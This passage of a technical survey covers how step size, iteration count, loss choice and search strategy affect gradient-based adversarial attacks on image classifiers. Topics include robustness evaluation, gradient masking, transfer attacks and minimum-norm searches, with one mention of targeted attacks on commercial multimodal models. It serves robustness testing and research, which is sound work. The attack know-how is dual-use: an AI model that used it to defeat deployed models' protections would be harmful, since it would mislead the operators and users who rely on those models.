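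Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, checked these claims, together with a related method called logit squeezing, which penalises large logits. The clean-pairing and squeezing models were not public, so they trained their own. They searched over a grid of step sizes and iteration counts, then repeated the attack from many random starts. Each figure is for 1,000 test images. On MNIST, with ε = 76.5/255, the accuracies were:

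| Training method | α = 2.55, T = 40, one start | α = 50, T = 200, one start | α = 50, T = 200, 10,000 starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Adversarial logit pairing | 96.0% | 93.8% | 88.9% |
| Adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |

The first column uses the standard settings of the time. Step sizes are on a scale from 0 to 255. Most of the apparent robustness of the two methods that need little compute disappears with better attack settings. The adversarially trained network loses only 7 points of accuracy, although its error rate still more than doubles, from 4.8% to 12.0%.

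Both α and T change between the first two columns, so the table doesn't separate their effects. The tuned step is about two-thirds of the budget, so just over three steps cross the whole box. This again looks more like a search over distant points than a gradual ascent.

On CIFAR-10, with ε = 16/255, the weak attack also put the defences in the wrong order:

| Training method | α = 2, T = 10, one start | α = 4, T = 400, one start | α = 4, T = 400, 100 starts |
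|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 2.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Logit squeezing | 27.0% | 7.0% | 1.7% |
| Adversarial logit pairing | 23.6% | 11.7% | 10.7% |
| Adversarial training | 16.0% | 7.6% | 6.7% |

Logit squeezing appears to be the best defence against an attack with ten steps of size 2, but it is far behind adversarial training under the strongest attack. A weak attack is therefore not necessarily equally weak against every model in a comparison, although people often excuse weak attacks by assuming that it is.

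Even the adversarially trained network's accuracy falls by more than half in this table. The ten-step attack has an αT of only 1.25ε, the same as the 2016 rule gives for BIM at ε = 8. This attack is too short even for a model with no suspicious defence.

Kannan and colleagues released a model fine-tuned on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. Mosbach and colleagues reduced its accuracy under targeted PGD from 31.8% to 10.0% with more and larger steps, and to 3.6% with 100 starts. Adversarial logit pairing did better on the two smaller data sets, where it matched or beat adversarial training even under the strongest attack. Mosbach and colleagues couldn't tell whether this gain was real robustness or just a more distorted loss.

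The loss around an image in these models has many separate local maxima, so the result depends heavily on the starting point. Mosbach and colleagues plotted the final loss of 10,000 runs on single images, and for some images only a few starts led to a loss high enough to guarantee an error. If one start in a thousand succeeds on an image, 100 starts have about a 10% chance of finding an adversarial example, and 10,000 starts are almost certain to find one. Mądry and colleagues had earlier found that 100,000 starts per image all ended at similar losses on their own networks. Both findings can be right because the networks differ, so the tester has to check the model at hand by adding starts until the accuracy stops falling.

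### When more steps don't help

All the settings so far rely on the gradient leading towards adversarial examples. Gradient masking refers to defences that make the gradient unreliable without removing those examples, so an attack can run for any number of steps and still fail.

The simplest case is a saturated loss, as in the overconfident CIFAR-10 model from the first section. Croce and Hein also tested a CIFAR-10 model whose developers had replaced the usual training loss. Its accuracy under PGD was 85.7% at all three step sizes, which on its own would suggest a very robust model. They then kept the step sizes, iterations and starts the same, but attacked a different loss:

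(largest logit of any wrong class) − (logit of the correct class)

This loss is positive exactly when the model is wrong. It doesn't pass through the softmax, so it doesn't flatten when the model is extremely confident. Accuracy fell to 1.9%, 0.5% and 1.4% at the three step sizes. Changing the loss lowered accuracy by more than 80 points here, whereas changing α had not lowered it at all.

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, re-tested several published defences already known to be weaker than their developers had reported. One was defensive distillation, a training method that saturates the network's last layer. On 100 images, the original attack left the model's accuracy at 95%. When the attack used the logits instead of the softmax output, accuracy dropped to 1%.

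Other defences have gradients, but these are misleading. A network with k-winners-take-all layers, which keep only the largest activations, has a very jagged loss, so the slope at one point is a poor guide to the slope nearby. Pintor and colleagues averaged the gradient over 2,000 random points around the image at each step. This change, together with more iterations and a corrected attack program, reduced accuracy from 67% to 9%. Defences that randomly transform the image before classifying it cause a similar problem, because the gradient is different each time the attack computes it. Similar averaging reduced the accuracy of one such defence from 32% to zero.

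Some defences contain a step with no useful derivative, such as JPEG compression. The original test of one JPEG defence created adversarial examples using the network without compression, then tried them on the full defence. Most of them failed, and accuracy stayed at 74%. Pintor and colleagues kept the compression in place but computed gradients as if it left the image unchanged. This approximation, together with a stronger attack, reduced accuracy to 1%.

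A loss that works against one model can fail against another. Croce and Hein also designed a loss that divides the logit difference by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits, so that rescaling the logits does not affect the loss. It solved the problem with defensive distillation. But Pintor and colleagues found that, on a defence that detects and rejects suspicious inputs, Auto-PGD left 68% accuracy with this loss and 3% with plain cross-entropy. Running at least two losses on any unfamiliar model is therefore worthwhile.

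### Checking for convergence

Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting the attack's success against the number of iterations, at least for a few inputs, and running the attack until the curve is flat. Doubling the chosen number of iterations, T, shouldn't produce more adversarial examples. They say the number needed is roughly proportional to ε and inversely proportional to α. At an L∞ budget of 8/255 with steps of 1/255, white-box attacks usually converge within 100 to 1,000 iterations, although attacks on one model took a million. The 2016 rule for BIM gives ten iterations at this budget and step size.

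The doubling test is easy and catches many bad evaluations, but it can't detect a badly chosen α. In the two-variable example, the attack with α = 0.1 passes the test even though it is stuck, because its loss is −0.91 after 10, 20 or 1,000 steps. The same thing happens on real networks. Croce and Hein ran PGD for 1,000 iterations on four adversarially trained models, with seven step sizes between ε/100 and 2ε. The loss levelled off after a few iterations at all but the smallest step sizes, which took longer but ended no higher. In every case it stayed below the loss Auto-PGD reached. They conclude that the number of iterations is a misleading measure of an attack's strength.

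A tester should therefore repeat the doubling test at several step sizes. If the runs level off at different accuracies, at least some of them stopped too early. If they all level off at the same accuracy, that is better evidence that they ran long enough, but a saturated loss can also produce agreement, as in the model that stayed at 85.7%.

Carlini and colleagues list other checks that don't depend on α or T:

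- An iterative attack should succeed more often than a single step.
- A larger budget should never lower the success rate.
- With no limit on the perturbation, the attack should always succeed.
- An attack that uses gradients should do better than one that doesn't.

The last of these would have shown that the standard attack on logit squeezing was too weak. Mosbach and colleagues also ran SPSA, an attack that estimates its direction from the model's outputs alone. On MNIST it left 54.1% accuracy, compared with 70.6% for PGD at the standard settings, even though PGD uses the model's weights.

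### Automatic signs of a failed attack

Such advice has had limited effect. Pintor and colleagues note that researchers found overestimated robustness in 13 defences that appeared after Carlini and colleagues published their guidelines. Pintor's group therefore turned the most common failures into six automated tests.

| Problem | Sign | Suggested repair |
|---|---|---|
| No usable gradient | The gradient is zero or the computer can't calculate it | Substitute an approximate derivative for the faulty component |
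| Noisy gradient | The loss changes by 10% or more, on average, at random points very close to the image | Average over many random points |
| Discarded success | An earlier point in the run fooled the model, but the final one doesn't | Return the best point instead of the last |
| Unfinished run | The best loss is still improving in the last ten steps | Increase α or T |
| Wrong stand-in | The examples fool a substitute model but not the real one | Attack the complete defence |
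| Dead end | The attack fails even with an unlimited budget | Change the loss |

The first two tests need only a few images and come before the attack, because tuning α on a useless gradient is pointless.

For the unfinished-run test, the program records the best loss so far at each step. It then divides the improvement over the last ten steps by the improvement over the whole run, and raises a warning if the result is 1% or more. In the two-variable example with α = 0.01, stopping after 50 steps gives 10%, well above the threshold. An attack with exactly ten steps can't pass, because the result is always 100% unless the attack made no progress.

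Two of the models that Pintor and colleagues tested had a measured robust accuracy of 48% at ε = 8/255. One was adversarially trained, and the attack had run for 100 steps without setting off any of the warnings. The other was an ensemble of networks trained to differ from one another, and its original evaluation had used ten steps of PGD. The unfinished-run warning appeared for every image in that evaluation, and the ensemble's accuracy fell to zero when the attack ran for 100 steps.

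Returning the last point even when an earlier one succeeded is a programming fault, but its effect depends on the step size. An attack that oscillates may cross into the wrong class on one step and back out on the next. In the example that starts at (0, 0.4) with α = 0.25, the loss is −0.46 after 9 steps and −1.96 after 10. If a loss above −1 meant a wrong label, a program that returns the last point would succeed with T = 9 and fail with T = 10. Pintor and colleagues found this fault in the PGD code of Foolbox, CleverHans, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox and Torchattacks. In the original evaluation of the randomly transformed images, the attack found an adversarial example along its path for a third of the inputs, but the program discarded it.

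Steps proportional to the raw gradient can also weaken an attack. The original test of the input-rejecting defence took 50 such steps, but the gradient was tiny, so the input hardly changed. When Pintor and colleagues normalised the gradient and doubled the number of steps, accuracy fell from 77% to 1%. BIM avoids this problem by using only the sign of the gradient.

The dead-end test is harder to interpret. Pintor and colleagues ran it on six well-regarded robust models, using ten images for each, and the unlimited attack failed on at least two images per model. They call all six evaluations unreliable. The warning is reasonable because an unlimited attack can always succeed in principle, but they did not then find a stronger attack that lowered any of the six accuracies. It remains unclear how much the problem matters at a budget of 8/255.

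Passing all six tests doesn't prove that a model is robust, as Pintor and colleagues acknowledge. The two-variable attack with α = 0.1 would pass the unfinished-run test after 20 steps, for the same reason it passes the doubling test.

### Tuning on the test images

When the aim is to measure robustness, a tester can legitimately choose attack settings by their results on the test set, though this would be cheating in most of machine learning. An adversarial example within the budget is a real error of the model, however many settings the tester tried. The tester can run a grid of step sizes and losses and count an image as robust only if every run fails on it. Carlini and colleagues recommend combining attacks image by image in this way, because two attacks with the same average success often succeed on different images.

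Tuning is a problem only when the purpose is to compare attacks. A new attack with carefully chosen settings will usually beat an old one at its defaults, so the result is weak evidence about which algorithm is better. Cinà and colleagues tried to avoid this by giving every attack in AttackBench the same maximum number of model evaluations, but they still ran each one at its default settings.

Carlini and colleagues say that settings can change an attack's success rate by an order of magnitude, and that papers should report all of them and how the researchers chose them. Many papers give only a label such as "PGD-20", which includes the number of iterations but not α, the number of starts or the loss. On the CIFAR-10 model with the replaced training loss, accuracy under 100 iterations of PGD could be 85.7% or 0.5%, depending on the other settings.

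## How the same settings affect transfer to other models

Extra iterations can make an attack less effective when the tester makes the examples on a source model and tries them on a different target model, although they never hurt on the source model itself if the program keeps the best point it finds. The attack uses only the source model's loss, so a step that raises this loss may do nothing to the target or even make its prediction more secure.

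### How a perturbation overfits

Suppose two models look at the same two pixels. Write u and v for the changes to those pixels, each limited to between −1 and 1. The losses are:

source: u + 2v − 1.8uv

target: u + 0.5v

Near the original image, raising either pixel raises both models' losses. But once v is above about 0.56, lowering u raises the source model's loss, because of the term −1.8uv, which only the source model has.

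| Attack on the source model | Final (u, v) | Source loss | Target loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, one step of 1 | (1, 1) | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| BIM, 10 steps of 0.1 | (0.2, 1) | 1.84 | 0.7 |
| BIM, 22 steps of 0.1 | (−1, 1) | 2.8 | −0.5 |

After 22 steps, BIM has reached the source model's maximum loss. The target model's loss is below 0, its value for the unaltered image.

Dong and colleagues compare making an adversarial example to training a model. The source model corresponds to the training data, and transfer to performance on new data. In these terms, FGSM underfits the source model and BIM overfits it.

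### One step against many in 2016

Kurakin and colleagues measured transfer between Inception networks on 1,000 ImageNet images, with ε = 16 on the scale from 0 to 255. They reported the share of altered images that also fooled the target, counting only images that the source model classified correctly before the attack and wrongly after it. They also gave the target's error rate on all 1,000 altered images. The source here is an Inception v3, and one target is a second Inception v3 trained from different random weights.

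| Attack | Transfer to the second Inception v3 | Transfer to Inception v4 | Error of the second Inception v3 on all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 56% | 47% | 52% |
| BIM | 46% | 33% | 51% |
| Repeated least-likely-class | 13% | 9% | 32% |

FGSM's lead over BIM almost vanishes in the last column. FGSM fools the source on fewer images, presumably the easier ones, so counting only its successes overstates how well it transfers. The least-likely-class attack does transfer badly. It fools the source on nearly every image, but the second network's 32% error is only about 10 points above its error on clean images.

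Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterative attacks overfit to the source network's particular weights, but they did not test this. They also found that a larger budget continues to improve transfer after it has almost stopped helping on the source. Between ε = 8 and ε = 16, the number of successful examples on the source rose by less than 1%, while the number that transferred rose by more than 20%.

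### Momentum

Dong and colleagues tried to keep the strength of an iterative attack without the overfitting. Their attack adds up past gradients and follows the sign of the total:

gₜ₊₁ = μgₜ + ∇ₓ loss(xₜ, y) / ‖∇ₓ loss(xₜ, y)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁)

The total g starts at zero. Dividing each gradient by its L1 norm stops one large gradient from dominating. The decay factor μ sets how much of the total carries over to the next step. Setting μ = 0 gives plain iteration, and μ = 1 gives every past gradient equal weight. In the two-pixel example, with μ = 1 and ten steps of 0.1, the total for u stays positive, so the attack ends at (1, 1), where the target's loss is 1.5, instead of at (0.2, 1).

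They tested the attack on 1,000 ImageNet images that all the models classified correctly, with ε = 16, T = 10, α = ε/T and μ = 1. With Inception v3 as the source, the success rates were:

| Attack | Inception v3 (source) | Inception v4 | Inception-ResNet v2 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 72.3% | 28.2% | 26.2% | 25.3% |
| Plain iteration | 100% | 22.8% | 19.9% | 16.2% |
| Momentum | 100% | 48.8% | 48.0% | 35.6% |

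Dong and colleagues also varied T from 1 to 10. At T = 1 the step size α = ε/T equals the whole budget, so the three attacks are identical and each succeeds against Inception v4 28.2% of the time. As T rises to 10, the success rate falls gradually to 22.8% for plain iteration but stays high with momentum, ending at 48.8%. Values of μ near 1 worked best on all three targets.

Momentum was much less effective against three networks with adversarial training, where it succeeded on 8–15% of images. Plain iteration managed 4–8%.

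Overfitting may not be the only reason that plain iteration transfers badly. With α = ε/T, a pixel whose steps sometimes reverse direction ends up less than ε from its original value. For ε = 16 and T = 10, a pixel that moves forward seven times and back three times changes by 6.4, whereas FGSM changes it by 16. If the signs were completely random, the typical change would be ε/√T, which is about 5 for T = 10 and 1.6 for T = 100. Raising T can therefore shrink the perturbation. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that momentum's steadier direction gives perturbations a greater L2 length, which may itself help transfer. Their experiments don't separate this effect from overfitting.

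### Scaling by past gradients

Tao and colleagues, whose 2023 study *Adapting Step-size* criticised sign steps, proposed using past gradients to set the length of each pixel's step. Their attack, AdaI-FGM, follows the current gradient. Write gₜ,ᵢ for the derivative for pixel i at iteration t. The attack first averages the squares of this pixel's derivatives so far:

vₜ,ᵢ = (g₁,ᵢ² + … + gₜ,ᵢ²) / t

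It then changes the pixel by

(α / √t) · gₜ,ᵢ / (√vₜ,ᵢ + δ/√t)

and projects the result back into the budget and the valid pixel range. The constant δ, set to 10⁻⁶, prevents division by zero. The factors of √t cancel, which leaves a simpler expression for the change:

α · gₜ,ᵢ / (√(g₁,ᵢ² + … + gₜ,ᵢ²) + δ)

This is AdaGrad, which developers also use to train models. The first step is practically α · sign(g). If a pixel's derivatives over three steps are 4, 4 and −1, its changes are α, 0.71α and −0.17α, for a total of 1.53α. Sign steps would give α, α and −α, so the small negative derivative would cancel a whole step.

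Two variants compute the average differently. One uses a moving average of the squares, in which older values gradually lose weight. The other averages the L1 norm of the whole gradient, so all pixels share one scale.

With Inception v3 as the source model, ε = 16 and T = 10, AdaI-FGM fooled Inception v4 on 45.7% of images, compared with 21.2% for plain iteration and 44.0% for momentum. On ResNet-101 the figures were 34.2%, 16.9% and 35.1%, in the same order. Plain iteration's success rate on the target models fell as T increased, while AdaI-FGM's stayed fairly stable.

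However, the comparison with plain iteration was uneven, because Tao and colleagues chose AdaI-FGM's α from seven values but fixed plain iteration's at ε/T. They chose 2⁻⁴, or 0.0625, for AdaI-FGM. If pixels run from 0 to 1, that is almost the whole budget, and AdaI-FGM's first step was about ten times as long as plain iteration's. If they run from −1 to 1, as Inception networks normally use, it is half the budget, and the first step was about five times as long.

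In a later paper, *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix*, Tao, Long and colleagues (2025) made examples on ResNet-34 with ε = 8/255, T = 10 and the same α = ε/10 for every attack. The targets included two vision transformers, ViT-S and Swin-T, which process an image as a sequence of patches. The last column of the table gives the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how much the altered images differ statistically from the originals.

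| Attack | Inception v3 | DenseNet-121 | ViT-S | Swin-T | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain iteration | 20.6% | 24.9% | 8.6% | 13.5% | 11.7 |
| AdaGrad scaling | 21.4% | 28.4% | 8.9% | 14.4% | 13.5 |
| Momentum | 36.8% | 47.2% | 17.4% | 26.0% | 30.3 |
| Momentum with scaling | 38.4% | 51.5% | 19.1% | 28.0% | 34.6 |
| NCS, a newer momentum attack | 62.8% | 80.2% | 35.6% | 49.5% | 60.7 |
| NCS with scaling | 64.5% | 83.2% | 37.4% | 52.2% | 63.5 |

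Here AdaGrad scaling raises the success rate of plain iteration by 0.3 to 3.5 points, rather than doubling it. The comparison isn't exact because the source model and budget differ from those used in 2023, but it suggests that much of the earlier gain came from the longer steps. The attacks that transfer best also tend to change the images most, although all have the same L∞ budget.

Raising the source model's loss faster doesn't guarantee better transfer. In the 2023 study, a version of AdaI-FGM with momentum raised that loss faster than Dong and colleagues' attack, but the two transferred about equally well to normally trained networks.

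### The best setting depends on the attack

Zhang, Yao and Wang (2024), in *Bag of Tricks to Boost Adversarial Transferability*, varied T from 1 to 20 for several iterative attacks. They made examples on VGG-16, a convolutional network, with ε = 16/255, and averaged the success rate over other networks, including transformers. Plain iteration transferred worse as T rose. It succeeded on 36.1% of images at the usual T = 10 and on 51.6% at its best setting. One momentum attack peaked at T = 5. Another, VMI-FGSM, samples 20 extra points at each step to steady its direction, and kept improving as T increased. It succeeded on 69.5% of images at T = 10 and on 73.8% at its best setting.

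Zhang and colleagues also tried step sizes between 0.8 and 1.2 times ε/T. Slightly longer steps helped several momentum attacks, but steps that were too long weakened attacks, especially PI-FGSM.

They then tried schedules that start with long steps and shorten them, so that gradients near the original image count for more. In one schedule, each step is about 37% as long as the one before, and the first uses 63% of the budget. This raised Dong and colleagues' momentum attack from 55.6% to 59.9% but lowered PI-FGSM from 60.2% to 52.1%. (The Binary Iterative Method also shortens its steps, by half each time, and its own section gives its transfer scores.)

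The adjusted settings also worked better against a commercial system. On 100 images sent to Google's image-recognition service, five attacks averaged 23.6% success with the usual settings, and adjusting the settings raised that average by 11.6 percentage points.

### Targeted attacks need more steps

Making a second model choose one particular wrong class is much harder than making it choose any wrong class, and researchers long thought that targeted examples hardly transferred. Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020) argue in *On Success and Simplicity* that researchers believed this partly because most tests had stopped after 20 iterations or fewer, before the attacks converged.

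They ran up to 300 iterations with ε = 16 and α = 2, and report that the results weren't sensitive to α. Their attack combined momentum with two ways of reducing overfitting. One randomly resizes and pads the image before computing each gradient, and the other smooths the gradient across neighbouring pixels. They compared the cross-entropy loss with a logit loss that simply raises the target class's logit. With ResNet-50 as the source, the targeted success rates were:

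| Target model | Loss | 20 steps | 100 steps | 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | Cross-entropy | 26.9% | 39.4% | 42.6% |
| DenseNet-121 | Logit | 29.3% | 63.3% | 72.5% |
| VGG-16 | Cross-entropy | 17.3% | 27.3% | 30.4% |
| VGG-16 | Logit | 24.0% | 55.7% | 62.7% |
| Inception v3 | Cross-entropy | 2.4% | 3.8% | 4.1% |
| Inception v3 | Logit | 3.0% | 7.2% | 9.4% |

The choice of loss seems to matter little for DenseNet-121 at 20 steps but makes a difference of 30 points at 300 steps. *Logit Margin Matters* (2023) repeated the logit runs five times and got averages of 31.4%, 64.0% and 71.8% for the same pair of models.

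Stopping early can also reverse the ranking of loss functions. When Zhao and colleagues used several source models at once, a more complicated loss called Po+Trip beat cross-entropy by 56.8% to 51.6% after 20 steps. After 100 steps, cross-entropy led by 87.7% to 84.4%.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the logit loss's advantage to gradient size. The cross-entropy gradient shrinks as the attack succeeds on the source model, while the logit loss has a constant derivative with respect to the target logit. But their attack uses sign steps, which ignore the gradient's size unless it rounds to zero, so size probably isn't the whole explanation. The gradients of the two losses also point in different directions. Cross-entropy pushes down the competing classes in proportion to the source model's probabilities, which may be specific to that model. In their tests, a loss based on the gap between the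 target logit and its strongest competitor also did worse than the plain logit loss, although its gradient doesn't shrink in the same way.

More steps alone aren't enough to make an attack transfer. *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation* (2022) ran targeted attacks from ResNet-50 to Inception v3 with the logit loss for between 10 and 400 iterations. Plain iteration and momentum never succeeded on more than 0.2% of images. With random resizing and padding, success rose from 0.2% at 10 iterations to 1.7% at 200. With Admix, which blends a little of other images into the input before computing the gradient, success rose from 1.4% at 10 iterations to 5.7% at 100, then barely changed.

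By 2026 the longer runs had become normal for targeted tests. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a benchmark covering convolutional networks, transformers and defences, uses 10 iterations for untargeted attacks and 300 for targeted ones.

*Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) tested targeted attacks on six commercial models that take both images and text, including GPT-5.4. The average success rate was 69.5% after 100 iterations, 85.5% after 300, 82.5% after 400 and 84.5% after 500. The gain from 100 to 300 iterations is clear and appeared on all six models. The later differences are small, given that each model was tested on only 100 image pairs. Between 300 and 500 iterations, success rose on two models, fell on three and stayed the same on one.

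### When extra steps hurt

The evidence that extra steps reduce transfer is strongest for untargeted plain iteration on a single source model with α = ε/T. Even there, smaller perturbations may cause part of the effect. A tester can check this by comparing runs whose perturbations have the same L2 norm.

Using several source models can reverse this result, so that iterative attacks transfer better than FGSM. Dong and colleagues averaged the logits of three networks, attacked the combination and tested the examples on a fourth. With Inception v3 as the fourth network, FGSM succeeded on 45.7% of images, plain iteration on 72.1% and momentum on 87.9%. With ResNet-152, the figures were 35.9%, 43.5% and 69.6%. This fits the overfitting explanation, since a perturbation that exploits a peculiarity of one network is less likely to raise the loss of the combination. But in an L2 test with six source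 models against an adversarially trained network, the one-step attack did better, succeeding on 32.4% of images compared with 19.9% for plain iteration.

*SoK* (2023), a study of how researchers evaluate black-box attacks, tracked 20 transfer attacks at every iteration. Most improved with more iterations, but some did not, and an attacker can't know the best stopping point in advance. *SoK* recommends comparing attacks at equal running time instead of equal iteration counts. Tao and colleagues (2025) found that ten iterations of NCS took about 14 times as long as ten iterations of the plain iterative attack.

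### Choosing settings without the target

Success on the source model poorly predicts transfer. In the 2025 comparison, every attack in the table above succeeded on at least 99.6% of images on ResNet-34, the source model, but success on Inception v3 ranged from 20.6% to 64.5%. Petrov and Hospedales searched by hand for settings that fooled the source model on nearly every image, which rules out weak attacks but can't identify the ones that transfer best.

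A better method is to use other models as stand-ins for the target. The tester makes examples on the source with several values of α, T and μ, picks the values that work best on the stand-ins, and then runs the attack on the real target. If few models are available, each can be the target in turn while the others serve as sources and stand-ins. The stand-ins should have different architectures. When Zhao and colleagues tested on networks similar to their sources, all three losses succeeded on 84–88% of images after 100 steps, so they were hard to tell apart. On unrelated networks, the logit loss did far better than the other two.

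If researchers instead choose settings by their scores on the final targets, they are using feedback that the supposed attacker doesn't have. They will also overstate success by picking lucky results. Suppose seven settings all have a true success rate of 40%, and each gets its own random sample of 100 images. The best of the seven will score about 47% on average, or about 42% with 1,000 images each. (If all seven use the same images, their scores rise and fall together, and the inflation is smaller.)

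Tao and colleagues (2025) chose the decay rate of their moving average by grid search, with transfer success as one of the criteria. The 2026 study of commercial models set its default to 300 iterations after comparing success on six of those models. Its scores on the same six models at 300 iterations are therefore biased as estimates of what an attacker without feedback would get, although the differences between 300, 400 and 500 iterations suggest that the bias is small.

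Tuning on the test images is still valid in a white-box test, because every error it finds is a real one. A transfer score instead estimates how often an attacker succeeds without access to the target model, and it can be very low even for a model with no robustness. In Dong and colleagues' tests, the Basic Iterative attack fooled Inception v3 on 26.7% of images when it used ResNet-152's gradients, and on 100% when it used Inception v3's own.

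## Searching for the smallest perturbation that works

One run of FGM, BIM or PGD shows only whether the attack changed an image's label within one budget ε. Testers turn these fixed-budget attacks into minimum-norm attacks by adding an outer loop that searches for the smallest ε that works. The loop runs the attack at one ε, records whether it succeeded, and uses the result to choose the next ε.

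Rauber, Brendel and Bethge (2017), who introduced the Foolbox library, call the smallest successful perturbation the most comparable measure of robustness, but concede that finding the true minimum is close to impossible in practice. The outer search finds only the smallest ε at which one particular attack works, and the true minimum may be smaller.

### Three ways to choose the next budget

The simplest search raises ε in equal increments. Nicolae and colleagues describe this for the minimal version of FGM in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. The user sets the increment and a maximum ε. The program starts at one increment, raises ε step by step, and returns the first image whose label changes. It stops if the next step would exceed the maximum. *Gradient-based attacks*, from the documentation for an older version of Foolbox, describes a similar sweep for FGSM, with 1,000 step sizes between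 0 and 1 by default.

Another option is to run the attack at every value on a fixed grid and report the smallest ε that worked. Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017) did this in *EAD* when they compared FGM and BIM with their own elastic-net attack, which penalises both the L1 and the L2 size of the perturbation. For L∞, the grid ran from 0.001 to 1 in steps of 0.001, giving 1,000 values of ε per image. BIM took ten steps at each value, so it used 10,000 gradients per image, slightly more than the elastic-net attack's 9,000.

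All the attacks were targeted. With a randomly chosen wrong class as the target, the L∞ results were:

| Data set | FGM success | FGM average ε | BIM success | BIM average ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 42.5% | 0.296 | 100% | 0.227 |
| CIFAR-10 | 52.3% | 0.047 | 100% | 0.018 |
| ImageNet | 3% | 0.014 | 100% | 0.010 |

FGM performed poorly even with a grid of a thousand values of ε, because the grid changes only the length of its step, not the direction. The averages cover only successful attacks, which makes FGM look better than it is. Its average of 0.014 on ImageNet, close to BIM's 0.010, comes from the 3% of images on which it succeeded.

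Cinà and colleagues use a faster search in AttackBench. For L∞ attacks it starts at ε = 1/255, doubles ε after a failure and halves it after a success. Once there is a failure at one budget and a success at a larger one, the answer should lie between them. Each remaining trial then tests the midpoint and discards half of the interval, which is called bisection. The search makes ten trials in all. If an attack works on some image at every ε from 5.3/255 upwards, they go as follows:

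| Trial | ε × 255 | Result | Remaining interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Failure | Above 1 |
| 2 | 2 | Failure | Above 2 |
| 3 | 4 | Failure | Above 4 |
| 4 | 8 | Success | 4 to 8 |
| 5 | 6 | Success | 4 to 6 |
| 6 | 5 | Failure | 5 to 6 |
| 7 | 5.5 | Success | 5 to 5.5 |
| 8 | 5.25 | Failure | 5.25 to 5.5 |
| 9 | 5.375 | Success | 5.25 to 5.375 |
| 10 | 5.3125 | Success | 5.25 to 5.3125 |

The tester reports 5.3125/255, the smallest ε that worked. Equal increments of 0.0625/255 would have needed 85 trials to get the same answer.

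The precision depends on how many trials the doubling uses. If the attack needed ε = 100/255, the search would fail seven times before succeeding at 128/255. The two remaining trials would narrow the interval to a width of only 16/255.

### What the search costs

A grid search needs 1,000 trials to find ε to within 0.001 on a range from 0 to 1. Bisection needs eleven, one to check that the attack works at ε = 1 and ten to narrow the range, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Doubling the resolution doubles the number of grid trials but adds only one bisection. Goyal and Chaudhari make the same comparison, O(n) against O(log n), to support their Binary Iterative Method, although that method halves the step within a run and doesn't search over values of ε.

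The saving matters far more for BIM than for FGM. FGM's gradient at the original image is the same for every ε, so the program can compute it once and then only classify the perturbed image at each new step length.

| Search | Trials | Gradients, FGM | Gradients, ten-step BIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full grid | 1,000 | 1 | 10,000 |
| Equal increments, first success at 0.018 | 18 | 1 | 180 |
| Bisection | 10 | 1 | 100 |

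The middle row uses BIM's average ε on CIFAR-10 from Chen and colleagues' study. On a model this vulnerable, raising ε step by step until the attack first succeeds takes less than twice as much computation as bisection. The trials in a grid can also all run at the same time, whereas each bisection step has to wait for the one before.

Not all software reuses the FGM gradient. AttackBench treats each attack as a black box and runs it again for every budget, so FGSM used about 20 backward passes per image when one would have been enough. *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (2026), which attacks detected adversarial examples a second time to correct them, uses a single gradient to search over the length of the FGSM step.

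### When success turns back into failure

Bisection assumes that if the attack succeeds at some ε, it also succeeds at every larger ε. Otherwise a failure at the midpoint doesn't justify discarding the lower half of the interval.

FGM can break this condition because all its candidates lie on one ray, a straight line that starts at the original image. The ray can enter a region with a wrong label and then leave it. Suppose it crosses one such region between 2.5/255 and 3.5/255 and enters another at 6/255. The AttackBench search would fail at 1/255, 2/255 and 4/255, succeed at 8/255, and then close in on 6/255, more than twice the correct value of 2.5/255. A search in equal steps of 1/255 would find the first region at 3/255, but steps of 2/255 would miss it.

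Networks that have gone through catastrophic overfitting, the sudden collapse of one-step adversarial training, are often fooled more by shorter steps than by longer ones. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) measured accuracy at 20%, 60% and 100% of the FGSM step and found this pattern after the collapse, whereas longer steps had fooled the network more often before it. In *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022), the loss around an image after a collapse was highest in the middle of the budget instead of at its edge. Searching over ε can expose such a network, but not always. At two points partway through the collapse, the 2021 study found no effective step length along the FGSM direction.

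An exact attack always finds a wrong label if there is one within the budget. Such an attack always meets the condition, because a larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one does.

 

Even an attack that always found the point with the highest loss would not be exact in this sense, because the model doesn't always mislabel that point. If the attack checked only that point, it could succeed at one budget and fail at a larger one.

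*Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017) runs an exact binary search using Reluplex, a program that proves whether an adversarial example exists within a given distance. The search interval initially runs from 0 to the distance of a known adversarial example, and bisection continues until its ends are less than 0.001 apart. When Reluplex finds no adversarial example within a distance, it has proved that none exists there, so the true minimum must lie in the final interval. The method is slow, which limits it to small networks. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) computes exact minimums on small MNIST networks two to three orders of magnitude faster than Reluplex under L∞.

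With BIM or PGD, only the upper end of the interval is certain. In the ten-trial example, the attack found a real adversarial example at 5.3125/255, but its failure at 5.25/255 shows only that one run did not find one.

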